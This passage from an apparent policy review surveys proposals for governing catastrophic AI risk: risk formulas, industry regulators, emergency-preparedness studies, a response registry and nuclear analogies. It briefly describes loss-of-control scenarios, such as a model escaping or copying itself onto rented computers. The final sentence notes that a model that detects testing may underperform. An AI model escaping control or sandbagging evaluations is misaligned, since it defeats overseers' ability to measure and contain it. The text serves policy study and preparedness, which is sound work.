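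The formula does not account well for escapes. A model in a sealed test environment can reach almost nothing, so the formula gives it a value close to zero. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in such an environment in July. Mehta anticipates this problem by setting a minimum reach score for capable models. With a minimum of 0.05, however, the model above would still count as only a tenth as dangerous as before while its owners were testing its ability to attack.

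The measure of testing can also, oddly, give a developer more credit for using its own employees than for admitting independent outsiders with poor access. It weights each hour by the tester's independence and access. The access weights, which Mehta calls placeholders, are 1.0 for someone who can see the model's internals and 0.2 for someone who can only send it questions. If in-house staff had full access and an independence weight of 0.3, 1,000 of their hours would count as 300, while 1,000 hours by fully independent outsiders who could only send questions would count as 200.

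The paper contains no experiments and plans to test the idea through future exercises. Mehta concedes that the comparison with banks has limits. Auditors can check a bank's accounts but have no equivalent record of "AI capital", and no central bank could rescue the world from an uncontrolled model. The coordinator he suggests, split between Commerce's export-control bureau and CAISI, has no power to demand reports. The warning layer looks more useful for now, because officials can compare incidents at several companies without first agreeing on a score.

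### An industry regulator

AI developers could also police one another through an industry body, as American brokerage firms and nuclear utilities do. Brokerage firms must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island. Its inspectors grade each plant confidentially, and a bad grade can raise the owner's insurance premium.

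An industry body can pay for scarce experts and change its standards quickly, and engineers may admit more to colleagues than to the government. But it has a conflict of interest, because its members fund it and would have to obey its rules. They may agree on weak standards, or on expensive ones that keep out smaller competitors.

The nuclear institute had advantages that an AI version would lack. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the utilities "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book of that title, because another meltdown could have closed all their plants. AI companies share some of that fear. But many utilities had local monopolies and lost little by sharing their mistakes with other utilities, while AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers. A public regulator could also shut the utilities down if self-regulation failed.

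Licensed private verifiers, like those in the FRONTIER Act, are a compromise. Mehta describes a related proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which private regulators would compete for business while the government set the results they had to achieve. If developers choose and pay their verifier, a strict verifier may lose clients. Credit-rating agencies faced the same pressure before the 2008 financial crisis. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report each year on the verifiers' independence, which would expose this problem without correcting it.

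### Planning for an AI emergency

Prevention may fail under any of these designs, so some researchers have focused on emergency response. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three hypothetical emergencies: a system that escapes control, a foreign theft of a model's weights, and a publicly released model that helps people develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, worried employees do not know whom in government to call. The paper's ten recommendations include a staffed hotline, inspectors based inside AI companies, regular drills and clearer duties for each agency.

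It also recommended an emergency unit to forecast dangerous AI abilities and alert national security officials, and cited the White House pandemic office as an example. Within a year of the study, that office had almost no staff. The Super Intelligence Force's work on incident reporting depends just as much on the president.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies have planned how to prevent disasters but not how to act together when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An official body would describe a set of emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan saying what they would do and when.

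If a model copied itself onto rented computers, the developer might expect the cloud company to close the account at once. The cloud company might plan to wait for a legal order, and the agency that could obtain one might expect the developer to ask. Each plan looks sensible separately, but reading them side by side in a registry would reveal the delay. Nobody has tried such a registry, and companies would have reasons to file vague plans, because a precise promise limits their choices later. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computers, and making companies post bonds that they forfeit if they fail to act.

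*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) bases planning on what a government must be able to do, such as cutting off a model's computing power, instead of guessing which emergency is most likely. It sets out eight scenarios for each of four dangers (biological attacks, cyber-attacks, loss of control and concentration of power), varying features such as whether the harm was intended. This was meant to avoid the bias of an earlier American exercise, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism.

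The team then judged whether each capability would help in each scenario, whether a government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. Existing institutions seemed able to handle parts of the biological and cyber scenarios. They did much worse on loss of control, where some scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated. Organising the government's response and acting jointly with other countries were useful under most strategies.

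These results favour building on existing bodies for biological and cyber emergencies and giving a specific body responsibility for loss of control, but they are very tentative. Team members supplied the ratings themselves, and they rated only a fifth of the 65 capabilities they had listed, each at most twice.

### The Catastrophic Risk Review

Phillips-Robins would start with a Catastrophic Risk Review, which would require existing agencies to search their own fields for very large risks they had neglected. This would address the agenda problem, since an agency could no longer ignore a danger just because Congress had never mentioned it.

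Agencies could judge what they found with break-even analysis, which they have used for counter-terrorism rules and which does not require them to know how likely a disaster is. Suppose a rule on AI tools for biology would cost $100 million a year and reduce the risk of an attack that would kill a million people by a tenth. If officials value each life saved at $10 million, the attack would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of which is $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of the attack without the rule is above 1 in 10,000. Officials can then judge from the evidence whether the chance is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

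A review would be cheap and would keep specialists where they are. It would work well for AI in medicines or power grids because those fields have their own agencies. A general-purpose model doesn't fall within any agency's field, so each agency might again assume that another was examining it. Overworked staff could also treat the review as paperwork or put it off, as may have happened with the catastrophe strategy that Congress required from Homeland Security in 2022.

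### Rare harms and present harms

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the law professor Noam Kolt argued that rare disasters deserve more attention. He said that AI proposals in Europe and the United States dealt mainly with immediate harms such as bias and invasions of privacy. Developers have little reason to prevent damage that falls on society in general, so he wanted regulators to prepare for it in advance. His description of the EU is now out of date, because the final AI Act imposes duties on providers of models with systemic risk, but his criticism still applies to many agencies that regulate particular uses of AI.

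Critics fear that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts from harms people already suffer. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made this argument and added that such talk lets company executives dominate the debate about regulation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in 2025, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about them, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about agencies, which have fixed budgets and a limited number of specialists. Britain's institute, for example, stopped focusing on bias when it turned to security.

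A common reply is that the two kinds of harm cannot be separated, because one general-purpose model can cause both. A hiring tool built on the model might reject qualified women, and a criminal might use the same model to help break into a hospital. Officials investigating either problem would need access to the model, people who understand it and a way to make the developer change it. It makes sense to pay for these once, and both kinds of regulator could share a group of testers.

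Everyday and catastrophic AI risks otherwise require different work. An investigator finds bias by comparing thousands of decisions, and a court can compensate the affected applicants afterwards. But a tester may find a dangerous hacking ability in a single afternoon, and officials have to act before anyone uses it. For similar reasons, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Chinese-led group of experts, recommends quick containment for frequent harms, and tests and shutdown plans before deployment for irreversible ones.

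Because the model is shared, a decision about one kind of risk can also cause the other. If Commerce suspends a model because of its hacking ability, a clinic that uses it to read scans loses the tool the same day. The official who signs the order needs to know who depends on the model, and the sector regulators have that information.

### What transfers from nuclear power

Several of these designs borrow features from nuclear regulation, including licences, resident inspectors and the Energy Department as host. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even if it does not provide a model to copy, because it also shows which policies will not work.

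Physical control is the hardest part of nuclear governance to transfer to AI, because someone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit, which is impossible with stolen uranium. Some researchers therefore want to control advanced chips as governments control uranium, and the 2024 framework's checks on buyers of computing power rest on the same reasoning. Chips are easier to control than weights because they are bulky and few companies make them. But hidden chips would be harder to detect than hidden uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling chips does nothing about a model that someone has already published or stolen.

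Another problem is that AI may change too quickly for reactor-style licensing. Under Trump's 2025 order, the nuclear regulator may take up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor, which might then run for decades. Mehta puts the cycle of AI progress at weeks to a few quarters, so a developer might replace a model before an 18-month review ended. Regulators could instead license the developer and its safety procedures, then inspect continually as models change. This would be closer to the work of inspectors based permanently at nuclear plants than to reactor licensing.

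Experts also disagree about how an AI disaster would happen. Nuclear engineers can list the pumps and valves that must fail before a core melts and estimate how often each one fails. Nobody can make such a list for losing control of an AI system, and some researchers doubt that this is a realistic danger. Even in nuclear safety, though, the regulator was concentrating on the wrong kind of accident before Three Mile Island.

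Lessons about organisations depend less on the technology. Separating promotion from regulation, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1974, makes sense whether the regulator inspects reactors or software. The works on domestic regulation in Hatz's review also favour regulators whose staff can check a company's claims themselves, routine reports of near misses, and rules that require developers to show that their risks are below a set limit. The last is the hardest to meet for AI, because a model that detects it is being tested may perform below its ability.
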